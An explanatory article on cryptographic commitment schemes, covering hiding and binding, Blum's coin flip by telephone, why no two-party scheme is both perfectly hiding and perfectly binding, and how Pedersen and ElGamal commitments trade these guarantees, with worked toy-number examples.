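# Perfectly binding or perfectly hiding: cryptographic commitments against an unbounded adversary

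## What do hiding and binding promise, and to whom?

A cryptographic commitment lets one party, the committer, fix a value now and reveal it later to another party, the receiver. A commitment scheme is the procedure they follow, and it should have two properties. Hiding means that the receiver cannot learn the value before the committer reveals it. Binding means that the committer cannot reveal any value except the original one. Haitner, Reingold and colleagues (2021), in *Inaccessible Entropy I*, compare this to locking a message in a safe and opening it later. Commitments are useful in sealed-bid auctions and in zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing why. Two parties with no outside help can have only one of the two properties against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so the designer of a scheme has to choose whether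 to give that level of protection to the committer, through hiding, or to the receiver, through binding.

In the encyclopedia entry *Commitment*, Crépeau credits the concept to Manuel Blum's work on coin flipping and the word to Shimon Even's contract-signing protocols of about the same time. He adds that an earlier scheme for "mental poker" had used commitments implicitly. Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau (1988) later set out the general properties a commitment must have in *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge*. They called the object a "blob" and left open how it was made.

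### A coin flip by telephone

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagined Alice and Bob, newly divorced and living in different cities, flipping a coin over the phone to decide who gets the car. Neither wants to speak first, because the other could then cheat. If Alice calls heads before Bob reports the flip, Bob can report tails. If Bob reports first, Alice can claim to have called whatever came up.

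A commitment solves this problem. In the commit phase, Alice chooses her call and sends Bob a commitment to it. Bob then flips his coin and announces the result. In the opening phase, Alice sends Bob the opening, which consists of her call and the random number she used to make the commitment, and Bob checks that the two produce what she sent him earlier. *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2008) describes a version without a coin, in which Alice commits to a random bit and Bob replies with another. The outcome depends on whether the two bits match, and it is random if at least one player is honest.

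Alice needs the random number because she has only two possible calls. Suppose she sent Bob a hash of the word "heads" alone, using a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string. Bob could hash "heads" and "tails" himself and see which one matched. Halevi (1997), in *Theory and Practice of Secret Commitment*, rejects this kind of scheme because the receiver can find the message by elimination when the list of possible messages is short, however good the hash function is. If Alice mixes in a fresh random number, Bob has to account for every value the number might have had.

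Blum's own scheme uses only squaring and can be shown with small numbers. Bob multiplies two primes and sends Alice the product n, here 3 × 11 = 33. The Jacobi symbol, which can be calculated quickly without the factors, sorts the numbers that share no factor with 33 into two classes, +1 and −1. Here +1 stands for heads and −1 for tails. Alice wants tails, so she picks a random number from the −1 class, say 13. She squares it to get 169, divides by 33 and sends Bob the remainder, 4.

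Four numbers below 33 have squares that leave a remainder of 4 on division by 33. Two of them, 2 and 31, are heads, and the other two, 13 and 20, are tails. The 4 therefore fits both calls equally well, and Blum wrote that Bob "ABSOLUTELY CANNOT DETERMINE" which one Alice chose. This even split follows from Blum's requirement that both primes leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4, as 3 and 11 do. Alice opens by sending 13, and Bob checks that its square leaves a remainder of 4 and that 13 is tails.

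To switch to heads after hearing Bob's flip, Alice would have to send 2 or 31 instead. But anyone who holds both 13 and 2 can factor 33, because their difference, 11, is one of the two primes. The same method works for any n of this type, so if Alice cannot factor n, she cannot cheat. 33 is easy to factor, but Blum used primes of 80 digits each and estimated that in 1980 a thousand Cray-1 supercomputers could not factor the product in five years.

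### Hiding and binding as games

Cryptographers make the two properties exact by turning each into a game that an adversary tries to win.

In the hiding game, the adversary plays the receiver. An honest committer picks 0 or 1 by a private coin flip and commits to it with a fresh random number. The adversary sees every message they exchange in the commit phase and must then guess the bit. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the measure of success is how far the adversary's chance of winning exceeds one half.

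In the binding game, the adversary plays the committer and need not follow the rules when making the commitment. It wins if it produces one commitment and two openings, to two different values, that the receiver would both accept. A committer who can do this can equivocate, meaning it can open the commitment to a value other than the one it first committed to. Guessing wins the hiding game half the time, but an adversary with no method should essentially never win the binding game.

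Hiding and binding each come in three strengths. Perfect security never fails against any adversary. A scheme is perfectly hiding if commitments to 0 and commitments to 1 have exactly the same probability distribution, and perfectly binding if no commitment has valid openings to two values. Statistical security also holds against any adversary, but it can fail with negligible probability. Computational security holds only against adversaries with limited computing power. Under computational hiding, commitments to 0 and to 1 may look completely different to someone with enough computing power. Under computational binding, a second opening may exist, as long as nobody can find it in a reasonable time. People often call both perfect and statistical security "unconditional" because neither depends on assuming that some problem is hard.

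A probability is "negligible" if it eventually drops below one over any polynomial in the security parameter (roughly, the length of the keys and random numbers) as that parameter grows. For practical purposes, Damgård and Nielsen suggest a concrete bound such as 2⁻⁵⁰, about one chance in a million billion. An adversary who made a million attempts a second would take about 36 years, on average, to succeed once. Where the guarantee is statistical, each attempt requires a new round with the honest party, so a faster computer does not improve the odds.

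By this measure Blum's scheme is statistically hiding, because Bob has a tiny chance of getting Alice to accept a bad n, one for which all the roots of any given square lie in the same class. Bob, who knows the factors, could then work out her call from the square. To test n, Alice has Bob send her 80 squares and, for each, demands a root from a class she picks at random. With a bad n Bob can meet only one of the two possible demands each time, so he passes all 80 with probability 2⁻⁸⁰. Brassard and colleagues describe a similar weakness in one of their own factoring schemes but still class it as unconditionally secure for the committer, arguing that "only luck" can help a cheating receiver.

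Computational guarantees need more care, because the theory calls a problem hard if the work needed to solve it grows faster than any polynomial as the numbers get bigger. Damgård and Nielsen warn that a problem can be hard in this sense and still be easy at the size somebody is actually using.

### What the coin inherits

*A Crash Course to Coin Flipping* (Laur, 2008) uses the two games to bound the unfairness of the coin flip for the car. If at least one player is honest, the unfairness is at most the larger of the scheme's hiding error and its binding error. The bound is not their sum because a dishonest player can exploit only one of them. Bob has to attack hiding to learn Alice's call before he answers, while Alice already knows her call and has to attack binding. If both errors are 2⁻⁵⁰, neither player can push the chance of winning more than 2⁻⁵⁰ away from one half.

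Laur's bound holds only if nobody quits early. Alice learns the outcome before Bob does, as soon as he announces his flip, and if she has lost she can hang up. If Bob then calls back and flips again, she can hang up after every loss and will eventually win the car. Binding does not help him, because it only prevents her from opening the commitment to a wrong value, and she can refuse to open it at all. Blum dealt with this outside the mathematics by having the players sign their key messages, so that a judge can force an unwilling player to finish.

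A commitment fixes a value, not what anyone will do later. Crépeau illustrates this with a sealed envelope that holds a note reading "I owe you $100", signed by Bob. The envelope ensures that the note will still read $100 when somebody opens it, but Bob may never let anyone open it, and he may never pay. Promises about what a party will do need something more, such as Blum's judge.

### What unlimited computing power can do

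An unbounded adversary has unlimited computing time. It can try every random number that the other party might have used, factor any integer, and solve any search problem that has a finite number of candidates, so security against it cannot depend on a computation taking too long. But it still has only the messages it received, and it cannot look at a random number that the other party drew in private and kept.

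Blum's scheme hides Alice's choice from a Bob with unlimited computing power, but it does not bind an Alice with the same power. Bob can list all four roots of 4, but two stand for heads and two for tails, and no further computing will tell him which one Alice had in mind. Haitner, Hoch and colleagues (2021) note in *Finding Collisions in Interactive Protocols* that under statistical hiding, a value the committer never opens stays hidden however long the receiver works on it. Alice, however, can cheat by factoring 33, finding 2 as well as 13, waiting for Bob's flip and sending whichever number wins.

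Suppose Alice now sends the cube instead of the square, and an odd number stands for tails. This is a small case of a scheme that Damgård and Nielsen build from RSA, the public-key encryption system. The cube of 13 is 2,197, which leaves a remainder of 19 on division by 33, and 13 is the only number below 33 whose cube gives that remainder. Alice therefore can't change her call from tails, however powerful she is. But an unbounded Bob can cube every number up to 32 until he gets a remainder of 19, and so learn her call before he flips. With a large n, a Bob with limited computing power would have to break RSA to find Alice's number. Learning only whether it is odd is no easier, because any method that guesses this slightly better than chance can be turned into one that recovers the whole number.

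In the squaring scheme, the 4 that Alice sends is no more tails than heads. It commits her to tails only because she knows 13 and does not know 2. If she knew both, she would not really have made a call. Brassard and colleagues call this a subtle point. In the cubing scheme, by contrast, the 19 does contain the call, and only Bob's limited computing power keeps him from reading it.

Unlimited computing power can also be no help to a committer who wants to cheat. Rivest's *Unconditionally Secure Commitment and Oblivious Transfer Schemes Using Private Channels* describes a scheme in which a trusted helper privately gives Bob a random pair of numbers that he later uses to check Alice's opening. To cheat, Alice must guess something about that pair that she cannot calculate, and her chance of success is at most one in p, where p is a large prime fixed in advance. The scheme requires a third person,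 which Alice and Bob do not have on the phone.

### Who gets which guarantee

Hiding protects the committer against a powerful receiver, and binding protects the receiver against a powerful committer. Calling a scheme "secure" can obscure this difference by suggesting that both parties get the same protection. With squaring, Alice is protected whatever computers Bob owns, while Bob relies on an assumption about what Alice can factor. With cubing, it is the other way round.

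The two schemes also differ in who picks n. Bob picks it for squaring and Alice picks it for cubing. In each case, the choice belongs to the party whose protection rests on factoring being hard, because that party loses if the other knows the factors. Damgård and Nielsen build the same rule into their definitions, and they require the other party to check the public values before relying on them. Cryptographers use "setup" to mean the stage before any commitment, when somebody fixes the public values.

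With two properties, each either computational or unconditional, there are four combinations:

| | Computational binding | Unconditional binding |
|---|---|---|
| Computational hiding | Each party relies on some problem being hard for the other | Receiver safe against any committer; committer relies on a hard problem (cubing) |
| Unconditional hiding | Committer safe against any receiver; receiver relies on a hard problem (squaring) | Neither party relies on a hard problem: **the case to examine** |

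Alice and Bob cannot, on their own, create a commitment that is both hiding and binding against an unbounded adversary, even though the locked safe commonly used to explain commitments has both properties.

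## Why can no scheme be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding?

No commitment scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, a result for which *Reexamination of Quantum Bit Commitment* cites Joe Kilian's 1988 work. The proof for perfect security takes only a few lines. Canetti and Haitner (2011) set it as homework for a cryptography course in *Problem Set 4*, with the statistical version as a bonus.

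### The perfect case

Suppose Alice and Bob use a perfectly hiding scheme in which the commitment is a single message. Alice calls heads, draws a random number r and sends the resulting message m. Because the scheme is perfectly hiding, m is exactly as likely to come from tails as from heads. Since heads can produce m, at least one random number, r′, must turn tails into m as well. If Alice later sends Bob "tails" and r′, his check will produce m and he will accept.

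An unbounded Alice can find r′ by trying every random number, so the scheme does not bind her. The same reasoning applies to any number of possible values. If a bidder makes a perfectly hiding commitment to a bid of $500, that commitment must also have an opening to $501 and to every other bid the scheme allows.

Damgård and Nielsen start by arguing that if no r′ existed for tails, an unbounded Bob could find this out by trying all the random numbers, and he would then know that Alice had called heads. An unbounded Alice could run the same search and cheat if it found an r′. The search finds an r′ in Blum's squaring scheme but not in the cubing scheme.

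### Allowing for small errors

Statistical hiding permits rare exceptions, such as a few messages that only heads can produce. If Alice sends one of these, she cannot switch to tails. To show that she can nearly always switch, the proof needs a measure of how common the exceptions are.

Call the two values 0 and 1. Let P₀(m) be the probability that an honest committer with value 0 sends m, and P₁(m) the same for value 1. The statistical distance between them, δ, is the largest difference in probability that the two values give to any set of messages. Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues (2009), in *Statistically Hiding Commitments and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Any One-Way Function*, define it this way:

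δ = max over all sets S of |P₀(S) − P₁(S)|

It equals half the sum of |P₀(m) − P₁(m)| over all messages. The sum is halved because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the total amount by which P₀ exceeds P₁ on some messages equals the total amount by which it falls short on others, and the sum counts both. Damgård and Nielsen leave out the halving, which doubles the figure but does not affect whether it is negligible.

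The distance δ ranges from 0, which is perfect hiding, to 1, where no message can come from both values. Bob's best strategy in the hiding game is to guess whichever value makes m more likely, and he then wins with probability ½ + δ/2.

Now assume perfect completeness, meaning that Bob always accepts an honest opening. The proof has four steps.

1. Alice commits honestly to 0 and sends m.
2. If P₁(m) is above zero, some random number r′ produces m from value 1. An honest committer to 1 could have sent m and opened it with r′, so Bob must accept that opening. Alice finds r′ by search.
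3. Alice fails only if m belongs to the set S of messages that value 1 never produces. Since P₁(S) = 0, the probability of this is P₀(S) − P₁(S), which by the definition of δ is at most δ.
4. Alice can therefore open to 1 with probability at least 1 − δ.

Statistical hiding requires δ to be negligible, and statistical binding requires 1 − δ to be negligible. The two quantities add up to 1, so they cannot both be negligible. If δ is 2⁻⁵⁰, Bob learns almost nothing, but Alice can equivocate with probability at least 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰. A compromise such as δ = ½ is no use to either party, because Bob guesses the value correctly three times in four and Alice can change it at least half the time.

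### An example with five messages

Suppose a scheme has five possible messages. A committer with value 0 sends a, b, c or d with equal chance, and a committer with value 1 sends b, c, d or e with equal chance.

| Message | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under value 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Probability under value 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Values Alice can open to | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

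The two rows of probabilities differ by 1/4 at a and by 1/4 at e, so δ, which is half the total, is 1/4. Bob learns the value for certain if he receives a or e, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise he guesses. He wins the hiding game with probability 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/2) = 5/8, which agrees with ½ + δ/2.

If Alice commits honestly to 0, she sends a with probability 1/4 and can open only to 0. With probability 3/4 she sends b, c or d and can open to either value. But the binding game does not require her to commit honestly, so she can pick b and always be able to open to either value.

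Even if Alice commits honestly, her chance of being able to switch values can be higher than the minimum of 1 − δ. Suppose committing to 0 produces message a 90% of the time and b otherwise, while committing to 1 produces b 90% of the time and a otherwise. Here δ is 0.8, so the proof guarantees only a 20% chance. But Alice can always switch, because either message can come from either value. Bob can still guess her value correctly 90% of the time, so a badly designed scheme like this one fails both parties.

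### Longer conversations

Many schemes take several messages in each direction. Bob might hope to gain by questioning Alice during the commit phase and later checking her opening against a random number he has kept secret, so that she does not know what he will check.

We can see why no scheme is both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding by laying out the possible conversations between Alice and Bob in a grid. Each row is a value and a random number that Alice might hold in private, and each column is a random number that Bob might have drawn. A row and a column together determine the whole conversation, so each cell can hold its transcript, the full list of messages in order.

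Suppose row 1 with column 1 gives transcript t, and row 2 with column 2 also gives t. Then row 1 with column 2 gives t as well. Alice, in row 1, starts with the first message of t. Bob, in column 2, replies as in t, because his reply depends only on his own random number and the messages so far. Alice has now seen the same messages as she did with column 1, so she continues as in t, and so on to the end. The cells containing t therefore form a complete block, with t wherever a row containing t meets a column containing t.

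Once Bob has seen the transcript, he therefore learns nothing more about Alice's value from his private number, so δ is the statistical distance between the transcripts for value 0 and those for value 1. Alice can search the block for a row with the other value. Whatever number Bob drew fits that row too, so he is in exactly the position he would have been in if Alice had honestly committed to the other value, and he has to accept. She fails only on transcripts that the other value never produces, which occur with probability at most δ.

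In the example with five messages, Alice could choose b, but in a longer protocol Bob's messages help determine the transcript, and she may not be able to steer it to one that suits her. She doesn't need to, because the proof lets her commit honestly. Damgård, Kilian and Salvail (1998), in *On the (Im)possibility of Basing Oblivious Transfer and Bit Commitment*, note that the impossibility holds even if both parties are certain to follow the commit phase. Bob therefore cannot protect himself by watching for suspicious behaviour in that phase. Unlimited computing power of his own would not help him either.

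Real protocols sometimes reject an honest opening by accident, and then some rows in the block are unsafe for Alice to use. Goldin, Lombardi and Morimae (2026), in *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications*, therefore have her choose at random among all the rows that fit the transcript and the value she wants to show. They prove that, given the transcript, Alice's true row is equally likely to be any of those that fit. The row she picks is thus distributed exactly like the private data of someone who honestly committed to that value, so Bob rejects it no more often than he would an honest opening.

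Their version of the binding game is also slightly different. Alice commits, someone then names 0 or 1 at random, and she has to open to that value. An honest committer succeeds half the time, so the measure of cheating is how far Alice can exceed one half. Call that excess η, and let γ be the chance that Bob rejects an honest opening. Their inequalities then amount to:

1 − δ ≤ 2(γ + η)

If γ and η are both negligible, δ is almost 1 and an unbounded Bob can read nearly every commitment. The example with five messages has γ = 0 and δ = 1/4, so η must be at least 3/8. Alice achieves exactly 3/8 by committing honestly to a random value. She fails only if she has sent a and has to show 1, or has sent e and has to show 0. This happens one time in eight, so she succeeds with probability 7/8, which is 3/8 more than 1/2.

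### Openings that exist and openings that someone can find

The proof first shows that a second opening exists, and then has Alice find it. Only the search requires unlimited computing power, since with a 256-bit random number she may have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. A scheme can therefore be computationally binding even if a second opening exists, provided that Alice cannot feasibly find it with limited computing power.

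Haitner and colleagues, in *Inaccessible Entropy I*, quantify this gap using entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose Alice makes a statistically hiding commitment to a random 100-bit message. As far as Bob can tell, about 2¹⁰⁰ messages remain possible, so the "real" entropy is almost 100 bits. But if the scheme is computationally binding, an Alice with limited computing power can open the commitment to only one of them, so the "accessible" entropy, the part she can use, is almost zero. If her computing power is unlimited, she can choose at random among everything that fits what she has already sent, so the two quantities can always be equal.

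An adversary that was good at only one kind of search could break the binding of some statistically hiding schemes, even if other problems stayed hard for it. *Finding Collisions in Interactive Protocols* describes an imaginary device, due to Simon, that takes a circuit and returns a collision, meaning two random inputs with the same output. Simon used it to show that functions that are hard to reverse can exist even when collisions are easy to find in every hash function. Fischlin later used the same device to break the binding of every statistically hiding commitment scheme with two rounds of messages.

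Nobody has proved that a second opening can exist and yet be hard to find. If P = NP, every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Checking an opening is quick, so finding a second one would be quick too. Goldin and colleagues note that nearly all classical cryptography would then be impossible.

Both statistically hiding and statistically binding commitments depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues proved that if any one-way function exists, so do statistically hiding commitments. Earlier work had shown that one-way functions also imply statistically binding commitments, and that without them no scheme can be both hiding and binding, even computationally.

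### What the proof assumes

The proof uses four premises.

- Only two parties take part, and each sees every message the other sends. With more participants, Alice could divide the information among several people, none of whom saw everything.
- Alice and Bob start with no related private data. The grid argument needs every row in a block to fit every column. A trusted helper who secretly gave Bob numbers related to Alice's would break that pattern.
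- No physical limit gets in the way. Messages arrive without noise, and Alice can store and search as much as she likes. If a noisy line garbled some of her messages at random, she would no longer know exactly what Bob had received.
- The messages are classical, meaning ordinary data that both parties can copy and keep. Quantum messages leave no shared transcript of this kind, so the grid argument does not apply to them.

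Dropping a premise does not always make a scheme both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. In *Constructions and Bounds for Unconditionally Secure Commitment Schemes* (2000), Blundo, Masucci and colleagues proved that no scheme with a trusted helper, like Rivest's, can reduce Alice's small chance of cheating to zero.

A helper who only publishes information achieves much less. If Alice and Bob both read the same public string, the proof applies once the string is fixed. The theorem therefore holds whether Alice, Bob or a stranger picks the public values, although the choice matters a great deal for computational security. Damgård and Nielsen (2001), in *Perfect Hiding and Perfect Binding Universally Composable Commitment Schemes*, built schemes around such a string that could be perfectly hiding or perfectly binding but not both.

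Damgård, Kilian and Salvail showed that a noisy channel can't make a commitment both hiding and binding against an unbounded adversary if Alice and Bob could simulate the channel over a noiseless one by adding random errors to their own messages.

Quantum messages alone do not remove the limit. Zhandry gives a separate proof for them in *CS 258*, a lecture course on quantum cryptography. Alice prepares two linked quantum systems, sends one to Bob and keeps the other. Perfect hiding means that Bob's system looks the same whether she committed to 0 or to 1. This implies that she can turn a commitment to 0 into a commitment to 1 by acting only on the system she kept. The grid argument therefore assumes classical messages, but the theorem also holds for quantum ones. If the messages are classical, a quantum computer makes no difference. Goldin and colleagues allow Bob to have one, and their proof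 still holds.

The theorem also covers only one scheme at a time. Alice gains nothing by committing to the same value under both a perfectly hiding scheme and a perfectly binding one, because the two messages together form a single scheme and an unbounded Bob can read the value from the second message. But Alice and Bob can each commit to a different value under a different scheme. If Alice's scheme is perfectly hiding and Bob's is perfectly binding, Alice has unconditional protection in both commitments, while Bob relies on a hard problem in both.

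## How do Pedersen and ElGamal commitments make opposite choices?

Pedersen and ElGamal commitments use the same mathematics and public values, but Pedersen commitments are perfectly hiding and ElGamal commitments are perfectly binding. An ElGamal commitment is a Pedersen commitment with one extra number attached. Because of that number, the unconditional protection goes to Bob, the receiver, instead of Alice, the committer.

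Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, needed a commitment for a dealer who splits a secret among several people so that a large enough group can recover it. In Feldman's earlier method, even a dealer with unlimited computing power could not hand out inconsistent shares, but the secret was safe only if a certain problem was hard to solve. Pedersen reversed these guarantees and called the two methods "dual to each other".

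### A group of eleven numbers

Both schemes need a group in which discrete logarithms are hard to compute. The powers of 4 modulo 23 form a toy version, far too small to be secure.

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 18 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 6 |

The next power, 4¹¹, leaves a remainder of 1, so the list starts again. These eleven numbers are the group, and its size, q, is 11. Multiplying two of them adds their exponents, which wrap round at 11. For example, 16 × 18 (4² × 4³) is 288, which leaves a remainder of 12, the same as 4⁵.

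The public values are g = 4 and h = 8. Since 8 is 4⁷, the discrete logarithm of h is a = 7. Anyone can read a from the table here, but real systems use groups with around 2²⁵⁶ members, usually points on an elliptic curve, and nobody could write out a table that large.

### Pedersen: every value fits

To commit to a value m between 0 and 10, Alice draws a random number r from the same range and sends

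C = gᵐhʳ

She opens the commitment by sending m and r, and Bob repeats the calculation. If she commits to 3 with r = 5, then g³ is 18 and h⁵ is 16, so C is 12.

But 12 is also what she would have sent for 9 with r = 1, because g⁹ is 13, h is 8, and 13 × 8 = 104 leaves 12. In fact all eleven values have an opening:

| Value m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
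| The r that gives C = 12 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 |

The proof of perfect hiding generalises this table. For any C and m, opening C to m requires an r such that hʳ = C/gᵐ. Because q is prime, the q powers h⁰ to h^(q−1) of any h other than 1 include each member of the group exactly once, so exactly one r works. Alice draws r uniformly, so C is equally likely to be any member of the group, whatever value she chose. The statistical distance δ between commitments to two different values is therefore 0.

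Alice needs a new r for every commitment. If she uses the same r twice, Bob can divide one commitment by the other, which cancels hʳ and leaves g raised to the difference between her two values.

### A second opening gives away the discrete logarithm

Suppose Alice finds two openings of the same commitment, (m, r) and (m′, r′), with different values. Writing h as gᵃ and comparing exponents gives

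m + ar = m′ + ar′

a = (m − m′)/(r′ − r)

with all arithmetic modulo q. The division always works. If r and r′ were equal, m and m′ would have to be equal too, and because q is prime, every number except 0 has an inverse.

For the openings (3, 5) and (9, 1), the formula gives a = (3 − 9)/(1 − 5) = −6/−4 = 3/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12 ≡ 1 (mod 11). So a = 3 × 6 = 18 ≡ 7 (mod 11).

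A program that equivocated successfully once in a thousand attempts would therefore also compute discrete logarithms once in a thousand attempts. If discrete logarithms are hard, no such program exists, and the scheme is computationally binding. Blum's coin flip is similar, since a second opening there reveals the factors of n. *Automated Cryptographic Analysis of the Pedersen Commitment Scheme* (2017) reports proofs of both properties, checked line by line with the proof tool EasyCrypt.

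The argument also runs backwards. Someone who knows a can open any commitment of their own to any value m′ by calculating

r′ = r + (m − m′)/a

Equivocating and finding the discrete logarithm of h are therefore equally hard.

### ElGamal: one more number

An ElGamal commitment to m is the pair

(gʳ, gᵐhʳ)

The second number in an ElGamal commitment is a Pedersen commitment. If Alice commits to 3 with r = 2, then modulo 23, g² is 16 and both h² and g³ are 18. The second number is g³h², and 18 × 18 = 324 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23, so she sends (16, 2).

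On its own, the 2 could be a commitment to any of the eleven values, but the 16 rules out ten of them. Only one exponent r below 11 makes 4ʳ equal 16, so r must be 2 and hʳ must be 18. Dividing 2 by 18 modulo 23 gives 18, which is g³, so m must be 3. Even an unbounded Alice cannot find a second opening, because none exists.

There are 11 × 11 = 121 possible choices of m and r. Pedersen's formula maps them to 11 commitments with 11 openings each, while ElGamal's maps them to 121 pairs with one opening each. Two different values therefore never produce the same ElGamal pair, so δ is 1 and an unbounded Bob can read every ElGamal commitment. He computes r from the first number, as in the example, and then m from the second.

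The ElGamal commitment reuses the public-key encryption system that Taher Elgamal described in 1985. The public key is h and the secret key is a. Alice commits by encrypting her value and opens the commitment by revealing r, so nobody needs the secret key. *Commitment Schemes* (2010), a set of University of Tartu lecture slides, explains that any secure encryption system can serve as a perfectly binding commitment in this way. If a ciphertext could come from two messages, the holder of the secret key would not know which one to recover.

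*Survey on Randomness Homomorphic Commitment Schemes* (Wülker, 2024) uses another version of the ElGamal commitment, in which the value m is itself a group element and the commitment is the pair (gʳ, mhʳ). This version is perfectly binding for the same reason. Multiplying two of these commitments multiplies the values inside them, whereas the values add when they are in the exponent.

### What ElGamal's hiding assumes

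ElGamal's hiding fails if Bob can compute discrete logarithms. Assuming he can't is not enough to guarantee hiding, because he might still learn something about m without finding r. The scheme relies on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which NCC Group's *On the Use of Pedersen Commitments for Confidential Payments* also states. Under this assumption, no efficient method given g, gᵃ and gᵇ can tell gᵃᵇ from a random member of the group noticeably better than by guessing.

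Suppose Bob can win the hiding game with probability ½ + ε. Carol has g, h, gʳ and a fourth number v, and wants to know whether v is hʳ or random. She picks one of two values m by a coin flip, sends Bob the pair (gʳ, gᵐv) and asks him which value it contains. If v is hʳ, the pair is a genuine commitment, and Bob is right with probability ½ + ε. If v is random, then gᵐv is random too, and he is right exactly half the time. Over many such challenges, Bob's success rate lets Carol distinguish the two cases better than by guessing, which is impossible under the assumption unless ε is negligible.

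Wülker bases the hiding on a weaker assumption, that nobody can compute gᵃᵇ from gᵃ and gᵇ. This assumption shows that Bob cannot recover the whole value, but he only has to tell two values apart to win the hiding game.

This difference affects the choice of group. Suppose Alice and Bob used all 22 nonzero remainders modulo 23, with g = 5, whose powers include them all. Only the even powers of 5 are squares, and Bob can test whether a number is a square by raising it to the power 11 and checking whether he gets 1. By testing h, gʳ and gᵐhʳ, he learns whether a, r and m + ar are even, and can then work out whether m is even. The test stays fast for numbers hundreds of digits long, where computing a discrete logarithm may be infeasible. The group of eleven avoids this leak because all its members are squares.

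Pedersen's binding and ElGamal's hiding rest on different computational assumptions. A fast method for computing discrete logarithms would break both, but a method that could only distinguish gᵃᵇ from a random group element, given gᵃ and gᵇ, would break ElGamal's hiding and leave Pedersen's binding intact. Such a method exists on some elliptic curves, where an extra operation called a pairing makes the two easy to distinguish even though discrete logarithms still appear to be hard.

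### Adding committed values

Both schemes let anyone add committed values without opening them. For example, if Alice's Pedersen commitment to 3 with r = 5 is 12, and her commitment to 4 with r = 2 is 8, their product is 96, which is 4 modulo 23. This is a commitment to 7 with r = 7. She can open the total without revealing either part, which is useful for checking sums of hidden payments or votes.

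We can add ElGamal commitments in the same way, by multiplying the first numbers together and the second numbers together. Committing to 3 with r = 2 gives (16, 2), and committing to 4 with r = 5 gives (12, 2). The second numbers happen to be equal, so only the first numbers distinguish the two values. The product is (8, 4), a commitment to 7 with r = 7.

The same property lets outsiders tamper with a commitment. If Alice commits to a bid of 3 by sending 12, a rival can multiply it by g to get 48, which reduces to 2. That is a commitment to 4 with the same r, and the rival can make it without knowing Alice's bid or r. When Alice opens her bid, the rival learns r and can open the bid of 4. This breaks neither hiding nor binding, since nobody learned a value early or changed one later. An auction that uses either scheme therefore needs further protection against copied bids.

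### One algorithm, two different failures

Someone who can compute discrete logarithms can turn both schemes into simple equations. In the Pedersen example, the discrete logarithm of 12 is 5 and that of h is 7, so

m + 7r = 5 (modulo 11)

This is one equation with two unknowns, and its eleven solutions are the eleven openings in the table. Bob still cannot tell which opening Alice used, but Alice now knows a, so she can switch to any of the others.

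In the ElGamal example, the discrete logarithm of 16 is 2 and that of 2 is 6. This gives two equations:

r = 2 and m + 7r = 6 (modulo 11)

They have one solution, m = 3. Bob can read the value, but Alice still has no way to change it.

Shor's quantum algorithm is a fast method of this kind, computing discrete logarithms in polynomial time, including on elliptic curves (*ECDSA.Fail*, 2026). The quantum computer evaluates gˣhʸ for a huge number of pairs (x, y) at once and detects a regular pattern among the pairs that give the same result. This is Pedersen's formula, so pairs that give the same result are openings of the same commitment. In the table of openings for 12, the pattern is that m falls by 7 modulo 11 whenever r rises by 1, and 7 is the discrete logarithm.

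Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimate that a quantum computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits could compute a discrete logarithm on Bitcoin's 256-bit curve in minutes. They say this attack would break the hiding of ElGamal commitments and the binding of Pedersen commitments. Their circuits need at least 70 million Toffoli gates, the operations that take up most of the running time, but *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites a later design that needs 25 to 28 million. In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), AI agents formalised the attack on another widely used curve, P-256, in the proof-checking language Lean.

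A fast method for computing discrete logarithms on ordinary computers would have the same effect. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear from the announcement whether discrete logarithms are still hard to compute.

Pedersen's hiding survives such an attack only if r stays secret. Babbush and colleagues point out that in Litecoin's private payments, the sender and receiver derive r through a key exchange that also relies on discrete logarithms. They conclude that a quantum attacker could recover r from the key exchange and then the amount, even though the commitment itself is perfectly hiding.

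### Who chose h?

If Alice chose h herself, she can cheat without a quantum computer. She can pick a = 7, calculate 4⁷ and publish h = 8. Bob cannot tell this 8 from one drawn at random. After committing to 3 with r = 5, she can open to 9 by calculating r′ = 5 + (3 − 9)/7, which is 1 modulo 11. *Break*, a programming exercise by duyuefeng0708, uses the same formula to open a commitment to 42 as 99, and then as five other values.

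Bob can break ElGamal's hiding if he has the same secret number. He receives (16, 2), raises 16 to the power 7 and gets 18, which is hʳ. He then divides 2 by 18 to get gᵐ. If m comes from a short list, such as bids in whole dollars, he can try each possibility until one matches.

| Who knows a | Pedersen | ElGamal |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, the committer | She can open to any value | She gains nothing |
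| Bob, the receiver | He gains nothing | He can read the value |

If only Alice and Bob are involved, Bob can choose h for Pedersen commitments and Alice can choose it for ElGamal commitments. MIT lecture notes set up Pedersen's scheme this way, with the receiver choosing a at random and keeping it secret. This won't convince an outsider, though, because Bob could have told Alice what a is.

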